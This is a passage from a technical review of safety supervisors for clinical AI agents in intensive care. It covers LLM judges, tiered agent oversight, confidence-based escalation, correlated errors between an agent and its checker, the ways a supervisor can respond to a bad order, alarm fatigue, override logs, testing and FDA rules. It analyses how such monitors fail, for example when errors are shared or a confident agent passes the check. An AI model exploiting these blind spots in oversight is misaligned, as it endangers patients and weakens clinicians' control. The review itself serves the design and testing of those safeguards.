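They also had trouble establishing how the judge calculated its scores. According to its output, it calculated coverage by dividing the number of matched risks by the total, but its prompt did not specify this calculation. The prompt also included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies, without specifying by how much. Clegg and colleagues want ordinary, traceable code to do such calculations, although a model would still be needed to identify "arterial oxygen saturation" and "SpO₂" as meaning the same thing.

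Longer instructions did not solve the problem, because lengthy profiles made the specialist agents stray from their tasks. The team cut the kidney specialist's critical list to two entries, which made the agents more consistent but left fewer dangers on the list.

Clegg and colleagues report no error rates, which they say depend on the model used. A judge's reliability may also depend on the task. In AnesTRACE, the anaesthesia test described earlier, the automated grader agreed with anaesthesiologists less closely on single decisions than on multi-step cases.

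### Tiered Agentic Oversight

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (TAO; Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) organises language-model agents like hospital staff. One model selects the roles a case needs, such as pharmacist or cardiologist, and another assigns them to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasons and whether to escalate. If an agent asks to escalate, the next tier can accept the case or return it with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

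The team compared TAO with ten other methods on five benchmarks. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Benchmark | Task | Single model, no examples | Best other method | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench (1 to 5) | Respond to unethical medical requests | 4.42 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Red teaming | Respond appropriately to difficult medical prompts | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | Answer multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
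| Medical Triage | Choose the action that fits a given ethical principle | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resist images designed to provoke unsafe advice | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

TAO came first on all five benchmarks, but some margins are small. Its lead on SafetyBench is 0.7 points, smaller than the reported variation of ±2.1 in its own score. The MedSafetyBench result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the scale as a harmfulness score, on which lower is safer, but treats higher scores as better.

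None of the benchmarks tests whether TAO would detect a wrong dose or a missed haemorrhage in a patient's record. Triage here means dividing scarce resources according to principles such as fairness, which has little to do with checking an ICU order.

The tests that removed or changed parts of TAO are more useful to designers. Removing the first-tier agents lowered safety the most. Putting the most capable models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, while using them only in the top tier did worse. This makes sense because the upper tiers see only the cases the first tier passes on.

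TAO could be too slow for some uses. On a test sample with the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash, it took 19.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for a single model. Under the 30-second limit used in AnesTRACE, a check of that length would leave about 10 seconds for the agent.

Six doctors also took part in a study with 20 triage scenarios. TAO alone was right in 8 (40%), and the doctors' feedback raised this to 12 (60%), a difference of only four scenarios. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own. The doctors agreed moderately well on when human review was necessary, but not on how confident they were that TAO had identified the main safety risks.

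### Escalating when the agent is unsure

Asking the agent how confident it is would take much less computation than running a second model. In the design by Pylarinou and colleagues, each agent reports a number between 0 and 1 and must refer the decision to a clinician if the number is below 0.75. The number is treated as 0 if it is missing or if the agent labels the case as outside its training. Some decisions, including changes to a surgical plan, always go to a clinician.

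Pylarinou and colleagues claim that letting a confident agent take routine actions without approval reduces alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention because they get too many alerts. They have no alert counts to support this, and their example conflicts with the design's own safety rules. In the example, an agent records a routine observation for a stable patient without asking anyone, but the rules require a clinician's signature before an agent writes any observation to the record.

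Even if the design reduced the number of alerts, it would do little to stop confident errors. An agent might well report a confidence of 0.95 for the enoxaparin order described earlier, and a supervisor that relied on this number would let the double dose through.

Pylarinou and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to be overconfident, particularly in unfamiliar situations. They plan to adjust the agent's confidence scores with data from 94 patients before any clinical use. However, one of their two methods would compare the agent's confidence with whether the patient got worse. It needs to compare confidence with whether the agent was right, because an agent can be confident and correct that a patient will remain stable.

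In a related method, Tan and colleagues asked a model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "True" to detect errors. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.85 for errors that varied and between 0.53 and 0.75 for self-consistent errors. Unlike semantic entropy, the method kept some ability to detect self-consistent errors.

TAO asked for human review more often when its final agent was highly confident. The confidence score measures how sure the agent is of its risk assessment, so it can be high when the agent judges a case to be dangerous. In a hospital, it would make sense to escalate decisions that could do serious harm even when the agent is confident.

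### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that 2% of an agent's recommendations are wrong, and a second model misses a tenth of the errors it checks. If the two models fail independently, 0.2% of recommendations are wrong and get through. But suppose that half the errors are ones both models make, for example because both learned the same outdated guideline. The second model then passes all of those and a tenth of the rest:

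2% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1.1%

In the 20-bed ICU with 300 recommendations a day, this is the difference between 0.6 and 3.3 undetected errors a day. More generally, if *e* is the agent's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that both models make, and *m* the share of the other errors that the checker misses, then:

errors that get through = *e* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*)

If half the errors are shared, even a checker that caught all the others would let 1% through. Reducing the shared fraction to a quarter, without otherwise improving the checker, would lower the total to 0.65%.

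Several studies suggest that different models' errors overlap heavily. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

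Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. A larger model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which the first model made a self-consistent error. If *s* were 9.6%, about 0.37% of recommendations would be errors that get through.

The two percentages measure different things. The 87% applies only to questions that the models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. The 9.6% is closer to *s*, but it is probably too low for a real checker, which may accept a wrong answer that it would not have produced. None of these studies measured the overlap for treatment recommendations in intensive care.

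### Different models, sources and data

Using a second model from another developer should help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture. Combining several models also improved safety in NOHARM. Every agent in the TAO results above was Gemini 2.5 Pro in a different role, and Kim and colleagues warn that such agents may make correlated errors.

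The supervisor also needs a good way to handle disagreement between models. In the Colombian test, at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often overruled it. A supervisor that flagged any disagreement for review would catch more errors, but it would also stop more recommendations that were sound.

Two models that learned the same mistake can still disagree if they consult different sources. A checker that has to find support in a current guideline could reject starch for sepsis even if its training data included recommendations to use it. The Colombian study likewise concludes that improving reliability requires better individual models or grounding answers in sources, rather than consensus.

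But neither change helps if every model works from the same faulty data. In the earlier potassium case, two very different models given the 06:00 result would both rate the dose as reasonable.

In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) describe Polaris, a system for phone calls with patients that their company, Hippocratic AI, sells and operates. A main model talks to the patient while more than thirty others handle narrow tasks, such as identifying drugs, spotting overdoses and deciding when to involve a person. In the company's own evaluation, medication errors fell from 3.1% with the main model alone to 0.01% with the full system.

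By the formula above, shared errors could then make up no more than about 0.3% of the main model's medication errors, far less than the other studies suggest. Narrow, specialised checks may share fewer errors than general-purpose models do. The company's reviewers may also have missed errors, and even a few missed errors could substantially change a rate as low as 0.01%.

The extra models did not improve Polaris's speech recognition, which had an error rate of 7.3% on medical terms with or without them. Mukherjee and colleagues note that many apparent reasoning errors start with a misheard word. With the extra models, errors in clarifying and recovering from misunderstandings fell from 7.8% to 2.0%. On the phone, the system can ask the patient to repeat the name of a drug, but it cannot ask an anaesthetised woman whether her abdomen hurts. Evidence of bleeding would have to come from a new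 blood test, a scan or a physical examination.

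## What the supervisor does when it objects

When a check fails, the supervisor has to decide what to do at the bedside. Refusing the order is safe for the enoxaparin overdose, because the patient can wait half an hour for a corrected dose. But if noradrenaline is holding up a patient's blood pressure, refusing the order can do more harm than the error.

### Seven responses

Zheng and colleagues plan a system that can refuse, warn and log, or ask a clinician to confirm. Hospitals already use other responses, such as a check by a second nurse, and the simplex architecture adds another, switching to a simpler controller. The table lists seven responses from weakest to strongest.

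| Response | When it fits | How fast it must act | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and record | Every check passes | Before the clinician reads the order | Staff may take the pass as proof that the plan is right |
| Annotate | The order is acceptable, but a fact in the record bears on it | Before the clinician reads the order | Routine notes bury the important one |
| Ask for missing data | The verdict depends on a value that is absent or too old | At once, with a limit on the wait | Treatment waits for a test |
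| Warn | The order is probably wrong, but a clinician could have a good reason for it | Before the clinician signs | Staff learn to click through |
| Hold for a second person | The harm would be serious and the treatment can wait | The second person answers within minutes | Nobody answers, and treatment comes late |
| Block | Almost nothing could make the order right | Before the clinician signs, and again at the pump | A sound treatment stops, or staff work around the block |
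| Switch to a fallback | The patient cannot go without treatment | Within seconds for a drug that acts in minutes | The fallback may not suit this patient |

The same failed check can call for different responses. Zheng and colleagues note that a check might be compulsory during sepsis treatment in an ICU but only advisory at an outpatient follow-up. The wait for new data also varies. If the latest potassium result is five hours old, an ICU's own blood gas analyser can usually supply a new one within minutes. Creatinine samples often have to go to the main laboratory, so requesting a new result delays treatment longer.

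Holding an order takes up a second person's time and often changes nothing. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where pharmacists reviewed warnings that doctors had overridden. The pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the cases, and doctors accepted 79.2% of these recommendations. That is about one accepted change for every 40 reviews, so it makes sense to reserve holds for orders that could cause serious harm.

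### An order that can wait and one that cannot

Suppose an agent recommends a penicillin-type antibiotic for an ICU patient with suspected sepsis, and the record lists "penicillin allergy" without describing the reaction. The supervisor could hold the order for ten minutes while a nurse phones the family to ask about it. A mild childhood rash would probably not rule out the drug, but a past collapse with throat swelling would.

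The American sepsis rules that Zheng and colleagues cite allow three hours for the first steps of treatment, including antibiotics, and a ten-minute hold uses about 6% of that time. But Zheng and colleagues also cite evidence that mortality rises with each hour of delay, so the hold needs a deadline, without which it could become an unintended block. If nobody has resolved the question after ten minutes, the supervisor should page a doctor and display the hospital's usual alternative for patients with a penicillin allergy.

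During an operation, a patient's mean blood pressure falls from 75 to 48 mmHg. The agent recommends 1,000 micrograms of phenylephrine, which narrows blood vessels, when a usual single dose is about 100. The patient's heart and brain may already be short of blood, so treatment cannot wait ten minutes. The supervisor should block the overdose and offer 100 micrograms on the same screen, because a refusal alone would leave the anaesthetist to work out the dose while the pressure keeps falling.

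If the dose were correct and the only problem the supervisor found were an old haemoglobin result, it should let the order through with a note. The anaesthetist could then treat the blood pressure first and look for bleeding straight afterwards.

### Choosing a fallback

Suppose a patient is receiving noradrenaline at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and an agent proposes raising the rate to 0.24 when 0.21 would be enough. The higher rate might push the patient's blood pressure somewhat above its target, but if the supervisor responds by stopping the pump, the pressure could fall to a life-threatening level within minutes.

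A supervisor can also stop an infusion by accident. If a syringe is about to run out and the agent's replacement order contains the wrong patient weight, blocking the order may leave the nurse without a valid prescription. For noradrenaline, "block" should therefore mean refusing the change and keeping the last rate a clinician approved.

Even that rate is safe only for a short time, because it will soon be too low if the patient starts to bleed and is already too high if the pressure has risen sharply. The fallback therefore has to include a person. The supervisor keeps the rate, calls the nurse, and shows the current pressure and its trend. The nurse adjusts the pump by hand within the range the doctor has ordered.

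Other drugs need different fallbacks. Stopping a potassium infusion for a few minutes is usually safe. Stopping insulin is right when blood sugar is falling fast, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for hours can become dangerously ill. The hospital has to write a fallback procedure for each drug in advance. Each procedure should use treatments that staff already know and have at hand, and it must still work if the agent and the supervisor both fail.

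### How often a flag is right

The choice of response also depends on how likely the supervisor is to be right. Sensitivity is the share of wrong recommendations that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it passes. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are seriously wrong, then:

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

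Suppose 2% of the 300 daily recommendations in the 20-bed ICU are seriously wrong, or 6 a day. A supervisor with 95% sensitivity and specificity catches 5.7 of them. It also flags 5% of the 294 sound recommendations, or 14.7 a day, so only 28% of its flags are right. The error rate, sensitivity and specificity are assumptions, but the example shows how much specificity matters. The last two rows use the 0.3% error rate from the earlier example of an agent with a perfect test score.

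| Serious errors | Specificity | Errors caught per day | False flags per day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 5.7 | 14.7 | 28% |
| 2% | 99% | 5.7 | 2.9 | 66% |
| 0.3% | 95% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 5% |
| 0.3% | 99% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 22% |

As the agent improves, the supervisor's flags become less likely to be correct, because the agent makes fewer errors but the number of sound recommendations the supervisor could flag by mistake barely changes. Adding checks has a similar effect. If a supervisor runs five checks, each with a specificity of 99%, and their false flags are independent, its overall specificity is about 95% (0.99⁵).

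The share of flags that are right helps to decide whether a flag should block an order. Let *q* be that share, *W* the harm from giving a wrong treatment, and *D* the harm from withholding a sound one. Blocking does less harm than passing when:

*q* × *W* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

If 28% of flags are correct, a hold is justified only when the wrong treatment is more than 2.6 times as harmful as withholding a sound one, but at 66% the wrong treatment only has to be about half as harmful. A ten-minute delay to an antibiotic does little harm, so even a fairly unreliable flag can justify a hold. Stopping noradrenaline is much worse than a small error in its rate, so even a reliable flag does not justify stopping it for such an error. The formula leaves out the clinician, who may catch a wrong order that the supervisor passes. It also assumes that blocking a wrong order does no harm, which is untrue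 if the patient needs some dose of the drug and has no fallback.

### Alarm and alert fatigue

A supervisor's flags would reach staff who already deal with constant alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 31 days in the five adult ICUs of a San Francisco medical center and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Trained nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

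More recent figures are no better. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues, 2023) reports 600,452 monitor alarms in an Australian ICU in one month of 2019. Staff acted on 5% of them. With ventilator alarms included, a new alarm started at each bed about every 69 seconds. Staff may have missed some alarms that needed action, so the share needing action may have been higher than 5%. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of ICU alarms needed action.

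Constant alarms, like too many alerts, can wear down attention. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor sounded repeated low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes such conditioned inattention as more dangerous than deliberately dismissing an alarm.

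In the first row of the table, the supervisor would raise about 20 flags a day, or one per bed. That is few compared with 187 alarms, but someone has to read each flag and compare it with the record. It is also still unclear whether cutting unnecessary alarms reduces fatigue, as Klopfenstein and colleagues point out.

Drug alerts are a closer comparison because they also concern orders. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, ICU clinicians override about 90% of warnings about potential drug interactions, and 84% of those overrides appear appropriate because the warnings are minor. Out of 100 warnings, clinicians would override about 76 appropriately and 14 inappropriately. Even if the 10 warnings they accepted were all useful, they would have acted on only 10 of the 24 that mattered.

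Override figures vary widely between hospitals and types of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 74.4% and 97.1% of kidney-related alerts. Reviewers judged between 27% and 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. These results suggest that clinicians often dismiss kidney warnings too, which is a bad sign for the kidney rule in the enoxaparin case.

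Some of these alerts are bad because the software ignores timing and patient data. In the teaching hospital described above, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts. About half of the alerts were for one combination, an oral anticoagulant with a low-molecular-weight heparin such as enoxaparin. According to the study, false alerts were partly due to a screening interval that was too broad. Switching a patient from one anticoagulant to the other could probably set off such an alert even if the patient never received both at once.

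### A trial of fewer alerts

The best test of a remedy in intensive care is a trial in nine Dutch ICUs, published in *The Lancet* in 2024. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan. A national panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists selected the interactions that mattered in an ICU, either because staff should always avoid the combination or because it required more than standard monitoring. The software showed alerts for those interactions and hid alerts for the ones the panel had rejected.

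The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which units switch to the new system in random order until all of them have it. One ICU was due to switch each month. The researchers could then compare patients treated before and after the switch without withdrawing alerts from units that already relied on them. Doctors knew which system they were using, so blinding was impossible.

The trial included 9,887 adults who had received at least two drugs. Patients treated under the tailored system received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, about 26% fewer than the 35.6 for the others. The difference was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%) after the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients. *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (Bakker, 2023) reports that monitoring of the remaining high-risk combinations also improved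 and that ICU stays were shorter.

The trial by Zheng and colleagues tailored alerts to the ICU as a setting, mainly by removing some of them, though the researchers describe the alerts as tailored to each patient's history. The panel had judged that 40% of the interactions it assessed were irrelevant in an ICU, where continuous monitoring makes some risks acceptable.

The trial does not isolate the effect of removing alerts, because only five of the nine ICUs had interaction alerts beforehand. The other four had none, so their results show the effect of adding tailored alerts. All nine also had staff training and were due to receive two reports on their own prescribing before the switch, which could have changed doctors' habits. The main outcome was how many risky combinations patients received, not how many patients those combinations injured.

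The result still supports a supervisor that flags less. Amsterdam UMC, which led the trial, said in Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* that other ICUs could adjust their existing systems by hand with minimal effort, using the researchers' published lists.

### A warning that became an order

Staff can also give a warning too much weight. In the Nevada case described earlier, the sepsis flag was formally just a warning, but the charge nurse treated it as an order to give fluids to a woman on dialysis. The hospital told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

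A better-designed flag might read: "Possible sepsis: blood pressure 82/40, temperature 38.6 °C. Check for kidney or heart failure before giving fluids." It would also let the nurse report that the flag does not fit the patient, which would pause the protocol until a doctor had reviewed the case.

Vague alerts waste staff time even when staff don't follow them blindly. UC Davis Health in California tried a chest sensor whose alerts, according to a nurse there, reported changes in vital signs without giving specifics. The hospital decided not to adopt it because the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital, an intensive care nurse estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Policy required bedside staff to check every alert, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente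 said that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

### What an override record must hold

If clinicians can overrule the supervisor, someone has to be able to tell later whether they had a good reason. Suppose the hospital makes the kidney rule a soft limit, and two patients like the woman with the clot both receive 50 mg of enoxaparin every 12 hours. Their drug charts look the same, but the override records could differ like this:

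| Entry | Justified override | Suppressed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and version | Kidney rule, version 12 | Kidney rule, version 12 |
| Data used | Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL from 06:00; clearance 21 mL/min | The same |
| Warning | On the doctor's screen at 10:12 | Generated at 10:12 but never displayed |
| Person responsible | Haematologist with authority to override | None |
| Reason | Clot grew on the once-daily dose; measuring drug levels | Blank |
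| Follow-up | Drug level measured after the third dose | None |

Zheng and colleagues distinguish justified overrides from failures, and by their distinction the second case is a failure because it has no authorised signer or reason. Their record would also hold the version of the rules in force at the time, the model's output, and the patient data behind each claim. Without the version number, a reviewer might judge a decision from March by a rule that the hospital introduced in June.

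The record must also show whether anyone has changed it. Zheng and colleagues propose a log that accepts new entries but never alters old ones. They cite hash chaining, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone adds a reason to an old override after a patient is injured, the codes no longer match.

A signature and a reason don't prove that the decision was sound. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason, at 33%, was "Will Monitor as Recommended". This is a promise, so the record should show whether the monitoring took place. The Dutch researchers planned to check this automatically by looking for a matching blood test, heart tracing or dose change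 after each risky drug combination.

People still have to review some overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by primary care clinicians with the highest override rates and found 68.2% appropriate. Many of the others put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. A hospital could review a sample each month and look at the rules as well as the clinicians. If most overrides of a rule are justified, the rule probably needs changing.

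In an emergency such as a sudden fall in blood pressure, the anaesthetist should be able to override a soft limit with one tap and add the reason after the operation. The software should save the time, the vital signs and the order at the moment of the override, and the log should mark the reason as a later entry.

When a clinician withdraws an appropriate order because of a false flag, the override records leave it out, and the log looks as if the supervisor caught an error. To find these cases, reviewers also need to sample the flags that clinicians accepted and check what happened to the patients who went without the treatment.

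## Testing the supervisor, and what regulators require

A hospital considering a supervisor needs to know how often the supervisor misses a dangerous recommendation and how often it stops a sound one. Nobody has measured either rate at the bedside for any of the designs described earlier. Developers can work towards that measurement through five kinds of test, which get slower and more expensive as they come closer to real care. Regulators ask for some of this evidence when software counts as a medical device, but the United States and the European Union use different criteria to decide which software does.

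### From old records to a controlled trial

| Test | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | How many sound orders the supervisor would have stopped | How well it catches the agent's own kinds of mistake |
| Inserted errors | The share of known errors it catches | Errors that nobody thought to insert |
| Simulation with clinicians | Whether staff respond well to its flags | How they respond after months of false flags |
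| Shadow trial | Flags per day, speed and missing data in the live system | Whether the flags would change anyone's decision |
| Controlled trial | The effect on treatment and injuries | Very rare failures, or the safety of the next version |

Xu and colleagues plan a similar sequence for the Clinical Harness, with acceptance criteria fixed before each step.

In a replay, developers feed the supervisor old orders with the patient data that existed when staff wrote them. When the supervisor checks an order written at 10:00, it must not have access to a result from 14:00, or it will look better than it is. Most past orders were sound, so a replay is a good way to count false blocks. If the supervisor stops 500 of 10,000 old orders and reviewers find nothing wrong with 450 of those 500, it would have interrupted 4.5% of all orders unnecessarily.

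Replays are less useful for finding errors the supervisor would miss. Clinicians wrote the old orders, and pharmacists had already corrected some of the bad ones. A doctor may misplace a decimal point but is unlikely to invent a normal creatinine result, as an agent might. Developers can run the agent itself on the old records, but the records show only how patients responded to the treatment they received.

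Testers can measure how often the supervisor misses errors by inserting some into a copy of the hospital's systems. They take a sound recommendation, then double the dose, change the patient's weight or delete the blood cultures, and check whether the supervisor flags the error. American hospitals already test their order systems in a similar way. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates hospitals, has them enter dangerous orders for fictitious patients and counts how many produce a warning.

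If a supervisor catches all 60 errors that testers insert, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5% (by the rule of three; 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If it misses one, they need 93 errors in total to reach the same conclusion. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, they need about 300 errors with no misses.

These limits hold only for errors of the kind inserted. Sixty double doses of enoxaparin, for patients with sixty different creatinine values, mostly test one line of code and don't test for outdated guidelines or missing cultures. Testing five kinds of error to the same standard takes about 300 cases. Testers can find more kinds in incident reports and in the agent's wrong answers on earlier tests. They should also hide the cases from the developers, who could otherwise write a rule for each error they had seen.

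A correct flag doesn't protect the patient if the physician dismisses it, so the next step is a simulation with clinicians. The most useful result is the share of wrong orders that still reach the mannequin. The Imperial College experiment tested physicians without a supervisor, and a similar experiment could give a supervisor to half of them. It would need a realistic number of false flags, because physicians who see only correct flags will trust the next one too readily. It would also need cases in which the supervisor passes a bad order, to test whether its approval makes physicians less careful. Even then, an hour of simulation is very different from a week of night shifts with a false flag every few hours.

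A shadow trial runs on live data with the output hidden from staff, so it shows how many flags each bed would produce, how long the checks take, and how often a result is late or missing. It can also expose faults that would not appear in a test copy, such as a laboratory feed that stops every night for maintenance. If the supervisor also reads clinicians' own orders and finds a dangerous one, someone has to warn the staff, and the researchers should agree on how before the trial starts.

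A shadow trial collects errors slowly. If the 20-bed ICU had 0.9 serious errors a day, the upper limit given earlier, it would take about 67 days for 60 to occur, and reviewers would have to find them among about 20,000 recommendations.

Only a controlled trial can show whether patients do better. Hospitals could use a stepped-wedge design, as the Dutch ICUs did for their tailored alerts. The trial would have to be large because injuries are fairly rare. Suppose, for illustration, that preventable drug injuries affected 2% of patients and the supervisor cut this to 1.5%. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 10,800 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be more than twice the size of the Dutch trial, and randomising whole units would require even more patients.

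Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. A trial that compares an agent and supervisor together with ordinary care cannot separate the supervisor's effect from the agent's. Comparing the pair with the agent alone would isolate the supervisor's effect, but half the patients would depend on an agent that no software checks. An ethics committee might accept this for routine orders but refuse it for noradrenaline.

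### Counting the errors that leave no trace

Once a supervisor is in use, its log still leaves out the errors it missed. In a 30-day month, the agent in the 20-bed ICU makes 9,000 recommendations. Suppose the supervisor flags 400 of them, and reviewers agree that 100 of those 400 were seriously wrong. The log would contain the same 100 errors whether the supervisor had missed none or 200.

Incident reports do little to fill this gap, because staff can report only what they notice and may never connect a late bleed with the enoxaparin dose.

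Random expert review can correct the count. A computer picks 500 of the 8,600 recommendations that the supervisor passed and mixes in some flagged ones, so that the reviewers cannot guess its verdict. The reviewers read the patient's record as well as the recommendation, so that they can find omissions. If they find two serious errors among the 500, the estimate for the whole month is:

2/500 × 8,600 ≈ 34 missed errors

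The supervisor therefore caught 100 of about 134 errors, or 75%. This estimate is very uncertain because the sample contained so few errors. The 95% interval for missed errors runs from about 4 to 124, so the true catch rate could be from 45% to 96%. Six months of reviews with similar results would narrow the range to roughly 62% to 85%.

The calculation works only if the hospital selects recommendations at random. It can review a larger share of those for high-risk drugs, such as insulin and anticoagulants, as long as it adjusts the totals for the extra sampling. Reviewers also overlook some errors, so the true number of errors is probably higher than the estimate. At five minutes each, 500 reviews a month would take one clinician about 42 hours.

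### What hospitals do after launch

Published accounts of clinical AI rarely describe this kind of follow-up. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. This finding does not quite support Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live, because a hospital may monitor a tool without publishing how. Still, another hospital looking for a working example would find none in these studies.

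General guidance is also scarce. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulation studies, and only one was a guideline. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists what a hospital should track, including missing values, performance in different groups of patients, and how often staff override the software. But *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, notes that researchers haven't yet established which measurements should trigger action. A hospital might see its supervisor's override rate rise from 30% to 45% and have no agreed basis for deciding whether to switch the supervisor off.

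*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a 2026 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes checking each case as it arises. It describes a monitor for software that looks for brain bleeds on scans. Five independent submodels examine the same scan, and the monitor measures how closely they agree with the main model. When agreement is low, the radiologist gets a warning while reading the scan. The monitor doesn't need access to the main model's internal workings, so it can work with the closed systems that vendors usually sell.

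This is close to a runtime safety layer, because the warning concerns one patient and arrives before the radiologist decides. The method would be harder to apply to drug orders, because two treatment plans can differ in many ways and both be reasonable, whereas models reading a scan only have to agree on whether it shows a bleed. All six models could also make the same mistake, as the studies of shared errors suggest. Stanford HAI acknowledges that measuring uncertainty is only one part of oversight, since flawed data and poor images can also cause errors. The brief urges policymakers to consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after launch.

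Regulatory approval provides little of the missing evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the United States by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The searches covered one trial registry and one publication database, so they may have missed some trials, but they would have to have missed hundreds to change the conclusion. Industry led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

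### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. A program has to meet all four criteria:

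1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result in the record or a published guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

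The FDA's main relaxation in January 2026 was for software that makes a single recommendation. The agency reads the third criterion as requiring software to offer options, so a program that gives one specific instruction is a device. It now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use. The National Law Review notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

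Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without the FDA review they would probably have needed before. They are particularly concerned about agents that act on their own while people monitor them from a distance. This arrangement works only if the agent recognises its limits and calls a doctor, which language models do badly. Goodman and Morgan compare the human monitor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. A separate supervisor would help because it does not wait for the agent to ask for help.

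The relaxation changes little for software that guides minute-by-minute treatment. The FDA moved its restriction on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, and on 29 January it deleted a leftover reference to the old position. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach is unchanged. The FDA reasons that a professional acting urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases under such pressure.

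An agent that recommends a noradrenaline rate while a patient's blood pressure is falling is therefore not exempt, but one that recommends enoxaparin for a stable ICU patient might be, because the doctor has time to look up the label. The exemption does not exclude software just because it is used in an ICU or operating room, and the FDA's list of exempt software includes standard order sets for admission to critical care.

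The boundary between these cases is unclear because, as Covington points out, the FDA has not defined "time-critical". Its examples help a little. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids is exempt, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is a device. Many ordinary ICU decisions, such as whether to start an antibiotic within the hour, fall between these two examples.

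### Whether a US supervisor is a device

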